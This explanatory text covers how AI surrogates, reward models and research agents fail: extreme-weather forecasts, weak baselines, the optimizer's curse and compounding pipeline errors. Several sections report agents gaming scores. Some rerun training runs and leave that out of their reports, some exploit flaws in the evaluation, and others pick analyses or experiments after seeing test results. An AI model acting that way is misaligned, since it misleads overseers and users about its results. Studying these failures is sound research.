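Surrogates are at their best in weather forecasting. AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Within days, anyone can compare the forecast with instrument records and measure its total error, including the part that comes from the physics-based model. The models' skill on ordinary days is well established because they go through thousands of these tests a year.

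That skill is much harder to establish for weather more extreme than anything in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They looked for weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the month, counting from 1979. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave.

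Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all days, but HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so checking one AI model against another would often have falsely reassured a forecaster.

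By October 2026 this conclusion had met a serious objection. These AI models learn to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best forecast by this measure is 39 °C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, so it would show either 36 °C or 42 °C. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore show some of the soft cap.

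Scoring the models only on days when a record fell also favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms don't count. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. Zhang also led the earlier study. Their figures for heat records are:

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not happen | Records predicted for each one observed |
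|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES scores better when only misses count, while the AI models generally score better at longer range when false alarms are penalized heavily. Biegert and colleagues find that the forecasts contain roughly the same information about extremes, and that the models differ mainly in how readily they predict one. To account for false alarms, the earlier study also selected cases by what the models had forecast, and HRES still did better.

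*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles rather than single forecasts for heat over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 50 or more, that together give a probability. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would fall. The physics-based ensemble had the less reliable uncertainty estimate, since between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every one of its forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2.

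Those percentages come from comparing the forecasts with the European Centre's own best estimate of the weather on a grid, and they depend on that choice of reference. When Wessel and colleagues used thermometers at 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI ensembles still did better, but about half of the records were hotter than every forecast in those ensembles. A grid square covers many kilometres and smooths out local peaks, which probably explains part of the difference. The list of records is also uncertain. ERA5 has about 623,000 for that year and the European Centre's estimate has 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both.

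The general claim that physics-based models are better at predicting record heat no longer holds for the newest AI ensembles. But the evidence covers one year of temperatures and doesn't settle the question for wind, storms or rain. Wessel and colleagues also don't rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating.

### Faster than what?

People accept the risks of a surrogate because it is fast, but in one large field many of the claims about speed don't hold up. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Of the 76 articles it found that claimed to beat a standard numerical solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning they made the standard solver look slower than it needed to be.

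One of McGreivy and Hakim's two rules for a fair comparison is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because standard solvers can also trade accuracy for speed. In a typical two-dimensional simulation, doubling the grid spacing leaves a quarter of the points and allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls by a factor of 8. Three doublings make the solver about 500 times faster. Researchers who time a rough surrogate against the solver at its finest setting may therefore measure a speedup that the solver could have achieved just by using a coarser grid.

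The other rule is to compare the surrogate with an efficient solver for the same problem. Some standard methods are orders of magnitude faster than others on the same equation, and choosing a fast one takes expertise that machine-learning researchers often lack.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten of the articles with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. One method that its developers had reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. In the other three, machine learning still had an advantage, but a smaller one. For example, a reported thousandfold speedup fell to sevenfold.

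Failures are rarely published. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results and none reported only negative ones. The review covers fluid-related equations and ends in April 2023, so the proportions may differ for newer work or other fields. It shows that in many cases there was no good reason to accept any inaccuracy in the surrogates, but it doesn't show that they are inaccurate.

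This is a problem for research agents, which can select their own tools, as King describes. An agent that needs a fast solver will find abstracts reporting speedups of a thousandfold or more, but McGreivy and Hakim suggest that the more impressive a result is, the more likely it is to rest on a weak baseline. An agent that trusts such an abstract may introduce a silent error and save no time. However, the agent can make the fair comparison itself, and more easily than a person, who would find it tedious. On a small version of the problem, it can coarsen the standard solver until the two methods are equally accurate, then time both.

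### Proposals for better reporting

McGreivy and Hakim want papers to plot accuracy against the amount of computation, compare with other machine-learning methods as well as standard solvers, and explain why their baseline is strong. They also suggest that journals and conferences accept some studies before the experiments begin, so that negative results get published too.

Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, calls for common standards across all fields that use surrogates. Most of the 20 recent studies she reviewed used their own data formats with little description of the data, and many chose their training runs by basic or improvised methods. She wants researchers to report how they sampled the inputs, how they estimated uncertainty, and how well the surrogate performs its intended task, not just its average error. She also considers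 the alternative of each field setting its own standards. The weather studies give some support to that alternative, since it took specialists to notice that an average forecast differs from a single simulated course of the weather.

Some information about a surrogate model would be useful in any field. Wessel and colleagues ask that conclusions about a forecasting model always come with the data used to judge it. It would also help to report the range of inputs in the training data in a form that software can read, so that an agent could check whether a 20-degree wing lies outside that range before relying on the model's answer.

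## Why picking the best-scoring result selects for error

Research agents typically use a surrogate to score hundreds or thousands of candidates, such as wing shapes, battery materials or training methods, and keep the one with the highest score. If the scores contain some error, the highest one tends to be too high, even if each score is right on average. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis.

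### How much a winner is overrated

Let candidate i have a true value vᵢ and a score

sᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ

where the error eᵢ is zero on average. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Then s_w is at least as large as s_b, and v_w is no larger than v_b. Subtracting the values from the scores gives

s_w − v_w ≥ s_b − v_b = e_b

The left side is how much the winner's score overstates its value, and the right side is candidate b's error. Since b is the best candidate regardless of the scores, its error is still zero on average. The winner is therefore overrated on average whenever errors can change which candidate wins.

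The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. If there are 1,000 of them and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is on average about 3.2 too high. The overestimate is about 1.5 for ten candidates, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million.

Usually some candidates really are better. If true values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, a candidate that scores s above the average has an expected true advantage of

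s × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

When true values and errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of a candidate's lead over the average score is expected to be error. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 above the average, measured in standard deviations of the error, of which about 2.3 is real and 2.3 is error. The search is still worthwhile, because a random pick would have no advantage on average, but reporting 4.6 would overstate the best candidate's true advantage by a factor of about two.

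If some scores are less reliable than others, the curse also affects which candidate wins. Let τ be 1. Candidate A scores 3 with a typical error of 0.5, so its expected advantage is 2.4. Candidate B scores 5 with a typical error of 2, so its expected advantage is only 1. An agent that keeps the highest score picks B, even though A has the larger expected advantage.

When the errors are random noise, measuring the winner again solves the reporting problem, since the new error didn't influence the choice. But a surrogate normally returns the same score for the same candidate every time, so rerunning it doesn't help.

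### Search leads away from the data

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review methods that look for a good design using only existing data. The simplest is to fit a surrogate S to the data and then improve a design x by repeatedly moving it a small step uphill:

x_new = x + η∇S(x)

Here ∇S(x) is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Since S is the true value plus an error, the design moves towards higher errors as well as higher true values. Many steps are likely to take the design outside the range of the training data, to a point where the surrogate greatly overestimates its true value.

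*Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025) gives an extreme case. The goal was to find the permeability of a porous material at each point from the pressure of the fluid flowing through it, using a surrogate trained on 6,000 simulated examples. When the search started from a random permeability pattern and followed only the surrogate, the resulting pressure had a relative error of 0.876. When a second network restricted the search to patterns like those in the training data, the error was 0.023. On an easier version with only two permeability values, the errors were 0.052 and 0.011, so the harm from an unrestricted search depends a lot on the problem.

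A surrogate with a better average score may not lead to a better result. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that some functions are easy to learn on average and easy to minimise when fully known, yet impossible to minimise from a reasonable number of examples. For one family of functions with values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the examples reveal the function almost everywhere except near its lowest point. Qian and colleagues prove that, for several standard search methods, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the path the search takes, which a test on randomly held-out data doesn't measure.

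One remedy is to make the surrogate deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar designs. The simplest version ranks candidates by

S(x) − k × u(x)

where u(x) is the estimated size of the error and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 2, candidate A from the earlier example gets 2 and candidate B gets 1, so the agent picks A. Another version, conservative objective models, changes the training instead. Developers let a search climb the unfinished surrogate, then train it to give lower predictions at the places the search reached.

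Pessimism works only if u is large where the surrogate is wrong, and sometimes it isn't, as with the wing at 20 degrees. A very cautious search also stays close to known designs, so it may miss a real improvement.

### Agents that design wings

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia et al., 2026) tests AI agents on this kind of search. The agent adjusts 38 features of a wing to maximize its ratio of lift to drag at speeds a little below that of sound. A surrogate called AeroTransformer predicts this ratio in about a second, while the reference fluid simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. In each search, the agent can use up to 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations, and it must recommend one wing, which the researchers grade by simulation.

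They first ran conventional optimizers. One searched with the surrogate alone and simulated the 32 wings with the best predictions. At medium load, only 26% of its simulations returned a score, and at low load none did. A version that used each simulation result to redirect its search got scores from 77% at medium load, but only 4% at low load. AeroTransformer was trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicted high scores for shapes that the simulation software couldn't handle.

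These failures are visible, so they waste time but don't mislead anyone. They also don't prove that the wings are bad. After the researchers changed one setting in the program that divides the surrounding air into cells, it processed 604 of the 1,913 shapes that had failed at that stage.

The error is silent when the simulation succeeds but gives a lower score than the surrogate predicted. In one run, an agent's first two wings had predicted ratios of 32.8 and 35.7 but simulated ratios of 32.1 and 33.2. The predicted ratio rose by 2.9 and the simulated ratio by only 1.1, so almost two thirds of the apparent improvement was error. The agent then subtracted a penalty from each prediction based on the wing's distance from the training data. Its next wing reached 33.4, and the one after was no better. Since the agent had based the penalty on just two results, this is weak evidence that the penalty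 was right.

Some agents also fitted their own predictors. In one run, an agent's predictor gave its second, third and fourth wings ratios of 34.1 to 34.8, about 12% above the simulated values, while AeroTransformer was within 0.5%. The agent stopped using its predictor to choose wings. In another run, an agent delayed testing a good family of wings partly because its own models disagreed with AeroTransformer. When it simulated one of these wings, the result was 24.89. AeroTransformer had predicted 24.85, while the agent's models had predicted only 22.9. Both agents discovered their predictors' errors only because they could run a simulation.

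Even a few simulations made the agents' recommendations much more reliable. Before the first simulation, 64 of their 90 recommended wings were valid, meaning that the simulation could score them. After four simulations, 87 were valid. The researchers continued 30 of these searches to 32 simulations. By then, the agents' best wings were about as good as those of the strongest conventional optimizers, though the agents and optimizers had different information and computing resources.

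The benchmark can't show how much the agents also exploited errors in the fluid simulation itself, because nobody built the wings. Keeping the best of 32 simulated scores favours designs whose performance the simulation overestimates. Rerunning the simulation wouldn't reveal these errors. When the researchers repeated one evaluation on a new machine, they got the same lift and drag to the last digit.

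### Reward models

AI developers ran into this problem earlier, when training chatbots. They train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which is a surrogate for human judgement fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges and smaller ones learned from its choices. As the researchers optimised answers against a small model, that model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply generated n answers and kept the best-scoring one, the true gain followed roughly

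gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and further selection makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

Later researchers tried pessimism here too. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used the lowest score, which almost eliminated the decline when they picked the best of n answers. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), because they found that all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall even without a separate reward model, in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices.

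### The best of many runs

The curse occurs even without a surrogate. Training the same AI model twice gives slightly different scores because the starting values and the order of the data are partly random. If repeated runs vary by about one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points higher than a typical run, even if nobody changed anything.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents doing this in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. At equal training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement and Fable's achieved none.

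Both agents nevertheless reported better scores, partly because they had rerun almost identical training runs. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores. That makes this look more like score gaming than a mistake, though they consider confusion possible too. In either case, a reader who sees only the best score can't correct for the reruns.

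Reporting every run would solve much of this, because readers could see how many attempts were made and how much the scores varied. Another remedy is a fresh test, in which the agent settles on one method, retrains it with new random starting values, and reports the average score on data that had no part in the choice.

The drop on fresh data can be large. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using one year's data, and their gains were two thirds smaller on a later year's data. Some of the drop may come from differences between the years. The paper also estimates that telling the agents apart reliably on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

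Selection also favours solutions that exploit a flaw in the test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of an agent's three attempts. Sixteen of them exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, more than five times the number with a genuinely new approach. Without the discarded attempts, it isn't clear how much of this came from keeping the best of three. These solutions would score highly again on a fresh test with the same flaw, so someone has to read the code to detect the exploit.

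### Selection built into the system

An agent may select on test scores because its developers designed it that way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each has a component that compares finished experiments and chooses which to develop or report, and that component could see results on the test data.

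To find out whether AI research systems used test scores to choose between experiments, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments in which those with the best training results also had the best test scores. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best training results in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the one with the worst. With the scores reversed, it chose the one with the best training results in 31.5% of trials and the one with the worst in 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. It chose the experiment with the worst training results in 1% of trials with the original scores and 10% with the scores reversed.

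Picking the best-scoring result inflates the reported score more when the test is small. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of about 70%, chance moves a score by about half a percentage point, so the best of five equally good methods would look at most about half a point too good. With 100 examples, it could look five points too good. The inflation is much larger when an agent tries hundreds of methods on a small test set.

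Luo and colleagues also let the systems choose 4 of 20 test datasets. The easiest datasets made up 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it had the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. An easy test can also make a method look better than it is, though this isn't an example of the optimizer's curse, because the systems chose the datasets before they had any results of their own.

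Readers of the finished papers could hardly have noticed the selection on test scores. An AI auditor that saw only the paper judged whether it had occurred with 53.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 70%, but it still wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects. Both systems used models that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents, but a record of the discarded experiments is needed whichever model is used.

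### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

In statistics, the candidates are often different analyses of the same data. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If there is no effect and the analyst fixes the method in advance, the result will be significant 5% of the time.

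Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Someone who tries k unrelated tests finds at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, so these rates correspond to about 15 and 76 tests. The request encouraged the agents to search for significant results, and a narrower instruction would leave less room for that. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which analyses to count after looking at the data.

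Running an agent's whole procedure on data with no effect, as in this experiment, shows how often it raises a false alarm. To correct one particular result, Gunsilius and colleagues instead replay the agent on random parts of the real data. They first run the code for its chosen analysis on each part. They then restart the agent from the original instructions on some parts where that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and on some where it doesn't. If the reported value is p, and the agent chooses the same analysis again with probability a₁ in the favourable parts and a₀ in the others, the corrected value is

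p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

If an agent is equally likely to choose an analysis whether or not the result looks good, the p-value needs no correction. But if the agent chooses the analysis 60% of the time when the result looks good and 20% of the time otherwise, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.085 after correction, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In simulations, this correction brought the false-alarm rate close to 5%.

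The agents' own accounts were a poor substitute for this test. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time and needed no correction.

Replaying is slow, since choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running its code. The method also assumes that the observations (or groups of them) are independent, that no person changed the instructions after seeing results, and that the agent's code is correct and its description of the analysis accurate. The correction would therefore not remove the effect of a silent coding error.

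Another remedy is to report every reasonable analysis. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to do this for 324 finance papers, with 62,409 analyses. To prevent selection, the agents fixed the list of alternatives before estimating any of them. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, on average 68% of the analyses gave the same direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10.

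Support also weakened as the agents moved away from the authors' choices. Among claims that the agents could reproduce, the original analysis was supportive in 81% of cases. Average support was 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more. This pattern would fit the authors having picked a favourable analysis, but it could also mean that they knew which analysis suited their data. Gao and Xiao warn against demanding that a finding survive every alternative analysis, because a real effect can lose significance when an alternative adds noise or measures something slightly different.

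## How an error grows or shrinks along a chain of steps

Once an agent has picked a result, later steps in the pipeline build on it. Depending on what those steps do, a mistake in the result can leave the final claim badly wrong, slightly off or unaffected.

### The product rule

If each of n steps goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

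(1 − p)ⁿ

If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, quote this figure for their own ten-stage system, in which a language model searches the medical literature, extracts data from the studies and helps combine them into one estimate. They think the figure greatly overstates the problem, because people make the decisions at five points and can correct errors there, ordinary code does the statistics, and leaving out one relevant study need not cause errors in later stages. But they have not yet measured the system's accuracy.

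The rule also assumes that errors are spread evenly over tasks. Suppose instead that half of all tasks are easy, with every step correct, and half are hard, with each step 90% likely to be correct. The average is still 95% per step, but the chance of ten correct steps rises to 67%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that were likely to fail anyway.

The same arithmetic has a hopeful side, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, emphasise. Solving the product rule for n gives the number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s:

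n ≈ ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Increasing its accuracy to 99.9% would look like a negligible improvement on a test of single steps, but it raises the number of steps to about 693.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that if a system never undoes its mistakes, no fixed error rate is low enough for chains of every length. For such a system, a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about 1 in 9,500 per step.

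### Catching errors on the way

Now suppose that a check catches a share d of the errors and stops the run whenever it catches one. A run reaches the end if no step sets off the check, which has probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. It reaches the end with every step right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The difference is the probability of delivering a wrong result:

(1 − pd)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten steps with a 5% error rate, the outcomes are as follows.

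| Share of errors caught | Runs stopped | Right result delivered | Wrong result delivered | Share of delivered results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 59.9% | 40.1% | 40% |
| 50% | 22.4% | 59.9% | 17.8% | 23% |
| 80% | 33.5% | 59.9% | 6.6% | 10% |
| 95% | 38.5% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 3% |

The third column never changes because a check that only stops the run doesn't produce any more correct results. It does make silent errors visible, which is very useful to the user. To deliver more correct results, the agent has to repair the errors the check finds. If it correctly repaired the 80% of errors that the check caught, only 1% of steps would stay wrong, and about 90% of runs would deliver a correct result.

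Longer pipelines need better checks. With 50 steps and checks that still catch 80% of errors, only 13% of runs reach the end, and 41% of those are wrong. Detection may also get worse as runs get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge each step of an agent's work. Their accuracy at locating the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs.

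### When the size of the error matters

So far each step has been either right or wrong. In numerical work, nearly every step is slightly wrong, and the question is how the inaccuracy develops. Let εₖ be the size of the error after k steps. If a step multiplies the error it inherits by at most L, and adds at most e of its own, then

εₖ₊₁ ≤ Lεₖ + e

Starting from an exact value, the error after n steps is at most

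e × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is about 2.6 for L = 1.05 and about 0.02 for L = 0.95. For L = 1, the errors add up to at most 0.1. So a difference of a few percent in how much each step amplifies or shrinks earlier errors affects the bound far more than a moderate reduction in e. When L is below 1, the bound stays below e/(1 − L) however long the chain is.

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers amplifies errors. If the true values are 1,000 and 990, a 1% error in the first can turn a difference of 10 into 20. Exponentials also amplify errors, which is why small errors in an energy barrier had such large effects on the predicted hopping rates of ions. In a chaotic system such as the weather, each time step amplifies errors on average.

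Other steps damp errors. When Paimon lets its simulated box of liquid settle, a slightly wrong starting density hardly matters, because the box drifts towards its natural density. An old method for finding the square root of 2 also damps errors. It repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1.5, the next value should be 1.4167. If a slip makes it 1.6 instead, the following values are 1.425, 1.41425 and 1.41421, which is correct to five decimal places. But damping only removes errors in the current value, so it can't correct a mistake in the problem being solved. If the program uses 3/x instead of 2/x, the method converges just as smoothly to the square root of 3.

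A step that makes a choice can either remove an error or amplify it. If the step picks the best of ten materials, an error too small to change the pick has no effect on later steps, while a slightly larger one makes them all work with a different material. A pipeline can also contain some steps that shrink errors and others that amplify them. In Hatton and Roberts's seismic comparison, one step reduced the disagreement between packages and later steps increased it again.

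Bias accumulates faster than random error. If L = 1 and each of 100 steps adds a bias of 0.001, the total is 0.1. Independent random errors of the same typical size partly cancel, so their total is typically about 0.001 × √100, or 0.01. Averaging 100 repetitions of the whole chain would cut the random part to 0.001 but leave the bias at 0.1.

Testing a single step measures e but not L. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model that predicts what will happen next. A planner applies the model repeatedly to look further ahead. Across the three versions, one-step error fell sevenfold, and success at reaching nearby goals rose from 78% to 94%. For more distant goals, the two versions with the lowest one-step error did worse than choosing actions at random, and picking the model by one-step error would have meant picking the worst of the three.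 These results come from one simple task with 50 attempts per condition.

### Five stages of a battery simulation

Park and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in Paimon's lithium simulation and how much different safeguards help. They divided the simulation into five stages: preparing the box, settling it with heavy hydrogen, settling it again with the true mass, the main run, and calculating the diffusivity.

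Because full runs are slow, they built a faster test with an automatic check after each stage. The check compares the agents' script or numbers with the correct ones. If the work passes, the agents receive the stored output of a correct simulation and continue from there. If it fails, the attempt ends.

The basic version of Paimon passed all five gates in 29.7% of 300 attempts, which corresponds to an average of 78% per stage. Park and colleagues then added safeguards one at a time:

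- **A shared file format.** Each file now contains a description of its contents, so the analysing agent no longer has to guess how to read another program's raw output. The pass rate at the main-run stage rose by about 30 percentage points, and errors at handovers disappeared there.
- **Reviewers.** Adding the two reviewing models raised the pass rate at the last stage by about 15 points. The share of attempts there that gave a wrong diffusivity within a factor of two of the right one, which a user would hardly notice, fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.
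- **Memory.** The agents received records of earlier successful runs with a different solvent. This helped a little at every stage and brought overall success to 74.7%.

Letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate to 90.0% in 100 attempts with one solvent. That is an average of 98% per stage, and at that rate a chain of ten stages would succeed 81% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that reliability on a chain of one length doesn't carry over to a longer chain, and that better models and better safeguards will remain necessary.

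They also take the falling pass rate from stage to stage as a sign that errors compound. But the rate falls partly because an attempt that fails a gate can never recover. A small error at one stage also can't damage the next, because the agents always continue from a correct output. The test measures how often each stage introduces an error, and the product rule is built into its design.

The 30 full runs carried out every simulation, so they don't have this limitation. In these runs, Paimon had the shared file format, the reviewers and the longer reasoning, but no memory. Twenty-two runs were free of errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. Park and colleagues then gave the same instructions and tools to a single agent running on GPT-5. Of its 30 runs, 17 passed, 12 had silent errors and one had a loud error, a faulty unit conversion that gave an impossible diffusivity.

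If the two systems were equally prone to silent errors, a gap as wide as 4 against 12 would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that this version of Paimon is less prone to them than this single agent, but Park and colleagues warn that a better single agent may well be possible. Perhaps more strikingly, 16 of the 17 serious errors in the two sets of runs were silent.

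### Does the error rate stay the same?

Outside such tests, the chance of an error may change as the work goes on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, rates them by the length of task (in human working time) that they complete in half of their attempts. Ord (2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*) suggested that the data fit a constant failure rate per minute of human work. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete about 80% of 20-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

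Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such success curves can't show this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk. After 30 minutes, 74% of attempts at the safer tasks are still running, but only 4% of attempts at the riskier ones. The average failure rate among the remaining attempts has dropped sharply, even though the rate for each task has stayed the same.

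Zhao therefore gave models the same steps inside tasks of two lengths. Each task was to compute a chain of numbers, each depending on the one before. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version were identical to the 24-step version. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, got all 24 of these steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model showed a larger drop at greater lengths. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, so part of the drop arose before the model had made any mistake.

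When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct 24th value, its error rate returned to that of the short task. An agent in a real pipeline could also restart partway through, but only from an intermediate result that someone had verified.

### Models that their own mistakes mislead

Sinha and colleagues found that errors can grow faster than the product rule predicts. They asked language models to keep a running total. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to the total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

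To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an inherited mistake didn't count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The largest models were almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is probably because a language model learns to continue text in the style of what came before, so it makes more errors when the earlier text contains them.

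The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the context also helped, but this works only when later steps don't need them. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the rechecking used up context and introduced new arithmetic errors. In a version of the task with all the additions in one turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model completed 432.

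These are models from 2025 on a toy problem, but newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must lead to the next. On sequences of 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, likewise reports that reliability increasingly depends on the software around the model, and that no theory can yet predict how performance declines.

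### Inherited errors and fresh ones

A result late in a chain can be wrong because the agent has become less careful or because it did correct work on a wrong input. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) separated these causes by having a small model, gpt-oss-20b, track an account balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions were percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong.

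In one set-up, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for a fresh agent. The failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, and nearly all of the increase came from errors already in the balance. When the balance before the fee was correct, the model got 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones wrong.

When a single agent kept the whole history in view, its failure rate per transaction rose from about 3% at the start to about 70% once the history was very long. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that extra blocks of text did far more harm to a counter that the model had to write down and read back at every step than to the model's handling of each item.

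Splitting up the work protects the agents from a long history but risks losing something at each handover. In this case it paid off:

| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen estimate that the advantage begins at about ten transactions, but they tested nothing shorter than 20. Even the better system got 90% of the longest accounts wrong. Errors accumulated more slowly with fresh agents, but these agents had no way to correct a wrong balance they received in a note.

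### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a chain of unreliable steps can be made extremely reliable. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

A fresh agent handles each move. It sees the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and gives the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps asking for answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability q, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

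qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ)

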